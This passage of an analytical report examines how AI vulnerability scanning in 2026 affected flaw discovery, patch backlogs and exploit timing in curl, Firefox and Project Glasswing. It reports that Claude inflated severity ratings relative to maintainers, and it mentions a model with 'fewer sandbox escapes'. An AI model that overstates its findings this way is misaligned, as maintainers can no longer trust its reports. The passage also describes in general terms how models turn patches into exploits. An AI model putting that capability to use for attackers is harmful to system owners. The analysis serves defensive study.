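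Reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven statistical models of how failures decline as engineers fix faults. The only one that fitted acceptably estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found, which implies that about 42 remained. The decline was slow, since half of the reported old flaws took more than two and a half years to find.

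Later work supports this finding. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both programs had become more secure, although today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

This evidence doesn't show how much of the decline came from people searching less. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they could not adjust for the number of searchers or their skill, which could matter a lot. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found, in a decade of flaw data, that factors outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's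 code changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Extra people may find more flaws, or they may be needed because there are more flaws to fix.

Still, repeated searching probably did deplete OpenBSD's flaws somewhat, because the drop was large and its developers kept working on security throughout. But it depleted only the flaws that people could find with the methods of 1998 to 2005.

### Firefox: 22 flaws, then 271

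AI makes it easier to repeat a search with the same level of skill, because anyone with access can run the same model on the same code again. But the best-known results of 2026 come from switching to a stronger model. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

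The twelvefold rise mostly shows how many flaws the first search missed. It would be strong evidence against depletion if both searches had used the same model and the same effort, but the second used a different model, Mythos Preview. The rise also doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview is, because Mozilla's announcement does not give the effort behind either search.

Mozilla nevertheless concluded that "the defects are finite". Its engineers had found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't, and had seen nothing from the model that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. They argue that Firefox is built in modules so that people can reason about it, which should limit how obscure its flaws can get. They also think easier discovery helps defenders most. When finding certain flaws took months of expert work, an attacker could spend those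 months looking for a single one, while Mozilla had to worry about all of them.

Any fixed version of a program has a finite number of flaws, so the useful part of the claim is that defenders can now find them all. Mozilla's evidence for that part is weaker, because a model can find examples of every kind of flaw and still miss many flaws of each kind. A good test would be to run Mythos Preview again on the same version of the code, with the same budget, and see whether it finds five more flaws or another hundred.

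### The single find in curl

In May 2026 curl seemed to have reached the point Mozilla hoped for. On 6 May its maintainers received the results of a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of code. The scan listed five "confirmed" security flaws, but the maintainers accepted only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug.

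This looked like depletion because curl had already been searched so many times. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for perhaps a dozen or more published flaws. Stenberg thought new problems were slowly getting harder to find, but warned that the search was not over.

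He had seen similar signs before. In the previous autumn, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, a weekly newsletter, reported that the maintainers had worked through 809 possible issues from two AI tools, about 15% of which led to fixes. He believed they had mostly dealt with the easy ones and spoke of a "diminishing return". The releases of 2026 went the other way:

| curl release | Weeks since previous release | curl flaws fixed | Flaws fixed per week |
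|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 9 | 4 | 0.4 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 8 | 1.1 |
| June 2026 | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |
| September 2026 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| October 2026 | 6 | 24 | 4.0 |

The September figure is low partly because the maintainers accepted no reports in July. The number of flaws due to be fixed in October's release grew from 22 to 24 before it came out. Two days after the release, the maintainers had confirmed another five, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*.

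Most of the June flaws must have been in the code that Mythos scanned, because the previous release had come out only a week before the results arrived. SecurityWeek reported that four of the 18 were medium severity and 14 were low severity. So Mythos found one low-severity flaw but missed several more serious ones.

October's release included an even clearer miss, the first curl flaw since 2023 that the maintainers rated high severity. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, explains that a malicious server could use it to run code on a computer uploading data to it, though so many conditions have to line up that a crash is far more likely. Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026) gives the affected versions as 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, which include the code Mythos scanned in May. The flaw involved the HTTP/2 protocol,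 which the May report had included among the areas covered, but the report listed no memory-safety flaws.

The May result therefore showed that one scan with one set-up had stopped finding flaws, though many remained in curl. Others kept finding them because they searched differently or for longer. AISLE reported 24 flaws from one audit, 18 of which became public on the day it announced them. Search effort was also growing fast. By late May, curl was receiving reports at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, so the rising counts don't show that its code was getting worse.

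In November, curl got another large scan, from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks important open-source projects. It reported 45 flaws. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), says the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had accepted only one from the May scan, even though they were less strict then about what counts as a low-severity flaw. But the two scans are hard to compare because they used different tools and their budgets are unknown.

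The severity of the flaws is more encouraging. The maintainers had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, and only one of those they had published was rated high. Stenberg says many recent reports involve "crazy" sequences of options that nobody is likely to use, and he thinks the number of possible combinations is almost infinite. Curl may therefore have a nearly endless supply of trivial flaws but few of the serious ones that an attacker would mainly care about.

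### Why the supply refills

A better searcher can find many more flaws in a program that seemed to have almost none left. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. An older model can recognise 100 of them, and each pass finds 80% of those that remain. Its first three passes find 80, 16 and 3 flaws, so the program looks almost clean. A newer model can recognise 400 of the original flaws, including the older model's 100. Of those 400, 301 remain, and its first pass finds about 240 at the same 80% rate.

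The older model's falling yield was real depletion, but only of the flaws it could recognise. Something like this probably happened in Firefox.

New code refills the supply even if the searchers never improve. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year, and searchers find and fix a quarter of the stock each year. The stock settles where additions and removals are equal, at

100 / 0.25 = 400 flaws.

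If AI helps defenders remove half of the stock each year, the stock settles at 200 flaws. If AI also helps programmers write three times as much code of the same quality, they add 300 flaws a year, and the stock settles at 600. The program then has more flaws than before AI arrived, even though defenders remove 300 a year instead of 100.

AI has made code cheap to produce. In autumn 2026, someone used AI agents to rewrite curl in the language Rust in a little over three weeks, for a claimed $8,600. The code grew from 185,000 lines to 340,000. At the rate Veracode once measured, 0.1 flaws per thousand lines, the new version would start with 34 flaws. That is only a rough estimate, because the amount of code predicts flaws poorly. In OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter found from 0 to 33 reported flaws per million new lines, and no significant link between the size of a change and the flaws it introduced.

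AI-written code could also be harder to check. Mozilla warns in a footnote that as AI does more of the programming, people may no longer be able to understand the code, and that bugs may then grow more complex faster than tools improve at finding them. This would undermine Mozilla's argument that defects are finite, which assumes that people can reason about the code.

Repairs can also introduce flaws. Rescorla assumed that patches never do, and said this assumption favoured the case for disclosure. Stenberg now sees researchers feed each batch of curl fixes to AI models as soon as it appears, to look for omissions and similar mistakes in nearby code. AI-written repairs need the same scrutiny. One of the 45 reports in November had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about.

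### Testing the 70–80% estimate

Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier methods found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. He infers that no future model will ever find as many old flaws as Mythos did, but he says the opposite view, that each new model will keep finding more elaborate flaws, is also reasonable.

The guess can be tested on Firefox, where the two AI searches found 293 flaws. If those were 80% of the total, about 73 would remain, and if they were 70%, about 126 would. This is only a rough check, because it treats all 293 as severe and ignores everything that people and fuzzers had found earlier. Still, if later models found 200 more flaws in the same old code, the two searches would have found less than 60% of the total.

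The estimate fits curl poorly. The May scan found none of the medium-severity flaws fixed in June and missed the high-severity one fixed in October. In Chauvin's defense, his figure includes flaws found by earlier tools, and he lists use-after-free mistakes among his exceptions. But the estimate is less useful if that exception covers the worst curl flaw in three years.

His estimate is more plausible for code that nobody has seriously searched. In heavily searched code, earlier tools have already found the easy flaws, and a single scan tends to miss the rest.

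### Stopping flaws before release

Catching flaws before release lowers the level at which the stock settles. In the earlier example, programmers add 100 flaws a year and searchers remove a quarter of the stock each year, so it settles at 400. If reviewers catch three-quarters of new flaws before release, only 25 a year get through, and the stock settles at 100. Without that review, searchers would have to remove flaws four times as fast to reach the same level.

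The best AI agents caught roughly three-quarters of the flaws in the code-review test described earlier, though real changes may be harder to judge. Curl already has AI tools review proposed changes alongside its human reviewers. Stenberg says the tools regularly catch problems, but that some bugs still get through. Chauvin expects such checks to make new code largely free of flaws. Flaws caught before release also never reach users' machines, so users don't have to install patches for them.

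Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most mistakes in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Google reported in 2024 that such mistakes had fallen from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to 24%, as its programmers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages. They left most of the old code in place, but the number of these flaws also fell, which suggests that the old code also had fewer flaws left that people could find.

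Curl would gain less from a memory-safe language. By Stenberg's count, one would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 flaws confirmed in 2026, or 17%. The other 67 were logic mistakes that a programmer can make in any language, such as sending a password to the wrong server. But the 14 include the high-severity flaw, so the 17% figure understates the benefit.

Rewriting old code also has drawbacks. Mozilla says it can't stop all other work to replace decades of C++. While the AI agents were converting curl to Rust, curl's maintainers fixed more than 200 bugs in the original, and the Rust version had none of those fixes.

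Formal verification can rule out mistakes of logic as well, but only those that the specification covers. The 25-year-old curl flaw let a program reuse a connection when it should have opened a new one. A proof would have caught it only if someone had first written down exactly when reuse is safe. Even deciding what counts as a flaw can be difficult, as with the three Mythos findings that curl's documentation already explained. Curl's developers also make about 11 changes a day, and each change to verified code could require a new proof. Verification is therefore more practical for small, stable components, such as an encryption routine, than for all of curl.

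## How long known flaws stay open

Closing the patch gap takes four stages: someone checks the report, a programmer writes a fix, the software's maker publishes it, and the machines' owners install it. In 2026 AI sped up the discovery of flaws much more than it sped up these four stages, so known flaws piled up.

### Where the queue forms

Suppose a project's maintainers receive 100 correct reports of flaws a month and have time to check 40 and write 30 fixes. Each month, 60 reports go unchecked and 10 checked flaws are left waiting for a fix. If an AI tool lets the maintainers check all 100 reports but they write only 30 fixes, 70 flaws a month still go unfixed, but all 70 are now checked and waiting for a fix. If a better tool lets them write all 100 fixes, the owners of machines that run the software have to install 100 fixes a month instead of 30.

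While a privately reported flaw is still unfixed, an attacker has to find it independently. Publishing the fix removes that protection, so faster checking and fixing can leave system owners worse off for a while if they don't also install fixes faster.

### Project Glasswing from May to November

Project Glasswing shows these queues on a large scale. Anthropic launched it in April 2026, giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their software.

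Anthropic had also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 23,019 candidate flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) to be real flaws, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real flaws of high or critical severity.

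Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported.

Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard that covers flaws of every severity. It uses "disclosed" for flaws reported privately to maintainers, as Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, pointed out, so most "disclosed" flaws are still secret. The table sets the counts that Anthropic (2026) published in May beside those that Anthropic (2026) published in November:

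| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the number of candidates grew by about 640 a week. Outside firms reviewed about 190 a week, and maintainers fixed about 23. By November maintainers had received 5,087 reports and had not yet fixed 4,458 of them. At 23 fixes a week, those would take nearly four years to fix. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, another sign that they were falling behind.

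In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes. Most reports were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers get before publication. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some fixes. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

The 90-day explanation no longer applies to the early reports. Maintainers had received 1,596 of them by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes counted in November were for flaws in these reports, 61% would still be unfixed more than five months later. The real share could be lower, because some reports were probably false alarms or duplicates, and some fixes may not have been counted.

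Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had fixed, so it leaves out the slow cases.

Anthropic's own backlog consisted of possible vulnerabilities that people had yet to check. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026), the company reported that it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It responded with OSS Scanner, which sends findings without human review straight to projects that ask for them. This service was behind curl's 45 reports in November.

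This gets reports out sooner by leaving maintainers to check them. By 9 November, curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of the 45 reports and decided that 19 of those 25 were not security flaws, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in *OSS Scanner*, the service's information page, that many projects already get more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service only to projects that are keeping up with verified serious reports.

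### Disputes over the Glasswing figures

The best-documented criticism comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (September 2026), he compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one line per finding. The dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed.

The gap had widened by November, when VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in the ledger, 15 more than in September. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count rose by 208, to 629.

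The ledger's count is probably too low. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, although some of those entries may come from work outside it. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because Anthropic leaves a finding's project and identifier out of the ledger until the disclosure period ends. Anthropic's published definitions don't fully account for a threefold difference.

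The fixed share also depends on which total is used. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) put it at less than 0.5% of all candidates, but the ledger's 217 fixes are 0.57% of the candidates and the dashboard's 629 are 1.7%. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, and by the dashboard's count they had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them.

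VulnCheck also took a jump in ledger entries marked as duplicates, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If an outsider had already reported the flaw, Anthropic marks the entry "withdrawn", a label that also covers other cases and applied to 419 entries in November. VulnCheck's worry is still reasonable, since Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic reported them.

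More than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries are duplicates, which casts doubt on the headline number of 37,966 candidates. If the candidates repeat one another as often, about 29,000 of them would be distinct.

The share judged real, 94.2% in November, is also a limited measure of impact because it includes duplicates of known flaws and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those in code that is hard to reach. Anthropic itself calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure.

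Claude also inflated severity ratings. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. This is consistent with the May review, where reviewers confirmed as high or critical 62.4% of the candidates that Claude had rated that way.

In June, Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand". He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

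The ledger partly addresses this. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, which anyone can check against the report once the details are public. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't altered the report since publishing the fingerprint, but not that the flaw is real or serious. Schneier also said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier couldn't know that without the missing data either.

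The May figures are less surprising when each stage is considered. Reviewers had checked 8% of the candidates, and maintainers had known about most of the reported flaws for only a short time. The low number of fixes was harder to excuse by November, and the most likely explanation is that maintainers were overloaded.

### Companies that fix their own code

Companies can fix their own code much faster than open-source maintainers fix theirs. In May, Anthropic said that customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, had used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, or 30 times the rate at which maintainers later fixed the flaws Glasswing found.

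The comparison is rough, because the 2,100 may include many minor flaws and come from an unknown number of companies. But Anthropic's explanation makes sense. A company's programmers can change its code as soon as they agree on a fix, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who get the report from a stranger. In one release, Mozilla, which pays its engineers, fixed all 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox.

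Other Glasswing partners also sped up their patching. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of fixes into one release, and Oracle said it was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are the companies' own accounts, and large technology firms have far more security staff than most of their customers.

### Fixes written by AI

AI can both find flaws and write fixes for them. The largest public test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran until August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and produced fixes for 11.

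Even the models of 2025 could fix most of the planted flaws they found. But a contest can accept a fix automatically if the attack stops working and the program still passes its tests. Maintainers also have to decide whether the change suits the rest of the program and whether they are willing to maintain it for years. A wrong fix can add a new flaw, as one proposed to curl in November would have done.

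TNW (2026) reported in August that a person still has to review every patch from a new Anthropic scanning scheme before it is applied. Anthropic also put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, which will pay for repairs, for automating scanning and patching, and for designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Credits for AI use should help more with writing fixes than with reviewing them, because review takes a maintainer's time even when the fix is good.

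### Why a fix gives the flaw away

Even when a program's maker withholds the details of a flaw, the fix shows where the mistake was to anyone who compares the old and new versions. If the new version checks the length of a message and the old one didn't, that person can guess that an overlong message causes trouble in the old one.

This comparison used to take skilled people weeks, which gave owners time to install the fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives earlier examples. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. In 2023 a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used network equipment, took about two weeks. Of 25 flaws that Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

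Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how long AI models need to turn a published fix into a working exploit. They gave Mythos Preview 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it produced working exploits for eight of the flaws. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. For 21 Windows flaws, they gave the model only the compiled program, without the source code. It again produced eight exploits, at an average cost of about $2,000, and each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

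Firefox fixes appear in Mozilla's public source code before users get them. The median wait for a release was 19 days. An attacker who had started on the first exploit as soon as the fix appeared would have had it about 18 days before users could install the repaired version. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

These tests covered only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser, and the Windows exploits work only for an attacker who already has access to the machine. A real attacker also has to find targets and avoid detection. Mythos Preview also failed on more than half of the flaws, although newer models may do better.

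### What attackers have done with published flaws

The number of flaws exploited in real attacks has also risen, though less sharply. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the monthly average of zero-days among these flaws rose from 8 to 11.

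These figures imply a bigger rise in the exploitation of known flaws. In 2025, about 96 of the 127 would have been zero-days, which leaves 31 known flaws, or 2.6 a month. In 2026, about 88 of the 141 would have been zero-days, which leaves 53, or 6.6 a month. That is about two and a half times the 2025 rate, though this is approximate because the averages are rounded.

Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study fixes and announcements. Greig recounts one of their examples, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that a defensive AI agent had found. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more were doing so within seven days.

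In November, Google found what looks like a more direct case, an AI framework designed to analyse fixes and generate exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). So somebody outside the AI companies' laboratories has at least tried to automate this work.

Published figures for the time from disclosure to attack vary widely. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Rapid7 found attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026. Rapid7 saw AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked, although AI used to prepare an exploit may leave no trace in the attack.

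In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) examined 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws and found a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and the government's confirmation of an attack. About 13% were under attack by the day of publication, while 47% took more than a year. These figures can overstate how long attackers took, because attacks can start long before the government confirms them. The catalogue also began only in November 2021, so a flaw published and exploited in 2015 counts as having taken at least six years.

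The two results can both be true. Attackers can start using a new flaw within days and still break into machines through old flaws years later, because many owners never installed the fix.

### How long owners take to install fixes

Installation times vary widely between machines. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, as an example of fast installation. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's enrolled machines, and it does not force a restart until day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those machines received the update.

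Most companies are much slower. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that the median time to patch was 87 days, even for flaws that attackers were known to be using (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

A list of open flaws mostly shows the ones that owners neglect, so it can make repair look slower than it is. Detectify, a company that scans its customers' systems for flaws, has data on 1,293 firms. Between 86% and 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old, according to *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026). But a firm that learned of 100 flaws every month, repaired 95 of them within the month and never repaired the other five would have 180 open flaws after three years. Of these, 165, or 92%, would be more than 90 days old, which is within Detectify's range.

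Repairs are sometimes delayed for ordinary reasons, such as poor tracking. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google executive deSouza (2026) explains that well-run companies automatically report each flaw to the person responsible for the affected system and check the repair afterwards. Others track flaws in spreadsheets and overlook whole systems, sometimes including the servers that control everyone's access, so flaws in those systems go unrepaired.

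### An exploit after one day, half the repairs after thirty

Take 100,000 machines that share one flaw. Attackers have an exploit one day after the fix comes out. Owners repair half of the machines in the first 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30, and so on. The share still open after t days is

0.5^(t/30).

| Days since the fix came out | Machines still open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97,700 |
| 7 | 85,100 |
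| 30 | 50,000 |
| 90 | 12,500 |
| 180 | 1,600 |

Nearly all the machines are open when the exploit arrives. To measure the total exposure, one can add up the days that each machine spends open after the exploit exists. A machine that is open on any given day stays open for another 30 / ln 2 ≈ 43 days on average, so the total is

97,700 × 43.3 ≈ 4.2 million machine-days.

If attackers had needed 30 days to write the exploit, only 50,000 machines would still have been vulnerable when they finished, and the total exposure would be about 2.2 million. Cutting the time to an exploit from a month to a day therefore roughly doubles the exposure, and cutting it further to an hour adds only about 2%.

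Once exploits arrive within a day, attackers gain little from writing each one faster, though they can still gain by writing exploits for more flaws. Owners have much more room to speed up repairs. If they repaired half of the remaining open machines every 7 days instead of every 30, the total would fall by 78%, to about 0.9 million. At Moody's halving time of 87 days, 79% of the machines would still be open a month after the fix is released.

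### Machines that nobody repairs

The example assumes that every machine eventually gets the fix. If owners instead never repair 5% of them, about 6,500 machines are still open after 180 days, and 5,000 of those will stay open until someone switches them off.

Flaws stay open longest in devices whose makers have stopped issuing updates. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malware from hundreds of small-office routers that Chinese state-backed hackers were using to hide their attacks. Most of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. In RAND's study, 13 of the 207 exploits (6%) were for products that no longer received updates.

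Routers and similar equipment attract attackers because they sit between an organisation and the internet. By Google's count, 14% of the flaws exploited from January to August 2026 were in such edge devices and security appliances, which would be about 20. Totolink, which makes router software, was among a handful of companies that accounted for many of the year's newly published flaws.

Fixes often exist for industrial controllers and medical devices, but the owners can't install them whenever they want. Xiao and colleagues list as reasons set maintenance periods, software that only the manufacturer can change, and guarantees that the equipment will keep running. If a factory stops its machines for maintenance once a year, a fix that comes out at a random time waits six months on average.

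Abandoned software may have nobody to write a fix. By November, Anthropic had received no acknowledgement for 1,452 (29%) of its reports to open-source projects. Many of those maintainers are probably just busy, but some of the projects may be abandoned.

The AI bug hunts make old devices more dangerous. Old and new models of a router often share code, so when the maker fixes a flaw in the new model, attackers learn of a flaw that the maker will never fix in the old one. If researchers publish ten such flaws a year, an abandoned router has 50 known flaws after five years, while an up-to-date one may have none.

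Owners can still limit the damage. DeSouza recommends separating vulnerable equipment from the rest of the network and blocking any outgoing connections the equipment doesn't need. The flaw remains, but it is harder to reach and harder to use to break into other systems. Households with an old router are unlikely to take these steps, and their only real fix is to replace it.

### The cost of haste

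The number of fixes has grown, which makes it harder to counter faster exploits by installing every fix immediately. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update of July 2026, according to Hendrix and Faler, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found. In November, Atlassian, which makes workplace software, fixed 318 flaws across its products and Google fixed 204 in Chrome, according to *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, a bulletin from the Czech academic network CESNET.

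A single Windows update can contain hundreds of fixes, so owners don't install them one at a time. But each fix changes the program and might break something. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious fault, an update with 100 fixes has about a 10% chance of causing at least one, and an update with 622 has about a 46% chance.

In mid-November, a series of outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had to ground flights nationwide. Hendrix and Faler took the outages as a sign that the rush to patch was breaking systems.

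The evidence links only one of the five outages to patching. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching flaws that AI had found. The aviation agency's problem was a network fault. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, but that doesn't rule out a faulty patch. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

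Organisations could reduce the risk by rushing only the fixes for flaws that attackers are likely to exploit. Google's researchers saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026, and *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also found that real attacks were concentrated in a small group of flaws. A company that could predict which flaws would be attacked could install those fixes the same day and test the rest properly.

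AI may make predictions about which flaws will be exploited less accurate. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and used one of those rated "unlikely" to take full control of the machine. Triggering a flaw is well short of an attack, but ratings based on what human attackers find difficult may not hold for AI.

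If a flaw is already under attack, deSouza suggests temporarily cutting off public access to the affected system, or isolating it, while staff test the fix. The company loses some service for a few days, but it can keep attackers from reaching the flaw without relying on an untested patch.

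## What an AI attacker can turn into access

An unpatched machine is an opportunity, but to use it an attacker must find a flaw, write an exploit for it, and move through a live network to something worth reaching. Any of these steps can hold up an attack, and AI has helped with some more than others.

### Where an attack gets stuck

Finding a flaw is the slow step when the target runs a small amount of code that people have already searched thoroughly. If the target has a known unpatched flaw, finding it takes almost no effort because the public catalogue already describes it.

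Writing the exploit is slow when the target has strong built-in protections. A browser's sandbox, for example, walls off the code that runs web pages from the rest of the computer. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that code usually needs another flaw to escape the sandbox.

Intrusions are hard because an intruder may get only one try before somebody notices. If an attack has 32 steps in a row and allows no second tries, an attacker who gets each step right 98% of the time completes the whole attack 52% of the time. That falls to 19% if the attacker gets each step right 95% of the time, and to 3% at 90%.

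A working exploit against a smart contract, a program that holds money on a blockchain, takes the money directly, without a further step. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts that thieves had robbed since January 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview found and exploited a flaw in all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

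### Exploit writing improved more clearly than discovery

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on exploit writing, into one index. The best scores on it had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line when it came out in April 2026, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models level, partly because they used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

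Epoch AI could not reach the same conclusion about discovery, because no public test of finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models. It instead looked at the number of high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 organisations, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The claim about severity is hard to reconcile with Project Glasswing, where maintainers rated far fewer of Claude's findings as serious than Claude did.

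Two newer tests measure exploit writing alone, since the researchers hand the model a flaw that somebody else found:

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 898 in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs |
| How researchers chose them | Known or strongly suspected to let an attacker run code | Not filtered for this |
| Built-in protections | On | Off |
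| Limit per attempt | 300 turns | Two hours |
| Mythos Preview ran its own code | 21 flaws | 157 flaws |
| Claude Opus 4.6 ran its own code | 0 flaws | 15 flaws |

The 21 successes gave control of the whole V8 process, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking over one browser tab. This is much less than control of the whole computer. The public exploits for one of the flaws worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time.

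*ExploitGym* (2026) is the better guide to ordinary flaws. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the total, but the test's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60–70% of the flaws can be used to run code, even with the protections off. On that basis, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the usable flaws in two hours each. It also ran its own code in another 69 tasks by exploiting a different flaw from the one it was given.

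These scores are already out of date. Goryachev reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor. Those percentages may include credit for partial progress, so they don't compare directly with 21 out of 41, but the test has little room left to measure improvement. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) says Anthropic also reports that its November model is better at finding flaws.

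### Real products with nothing planted

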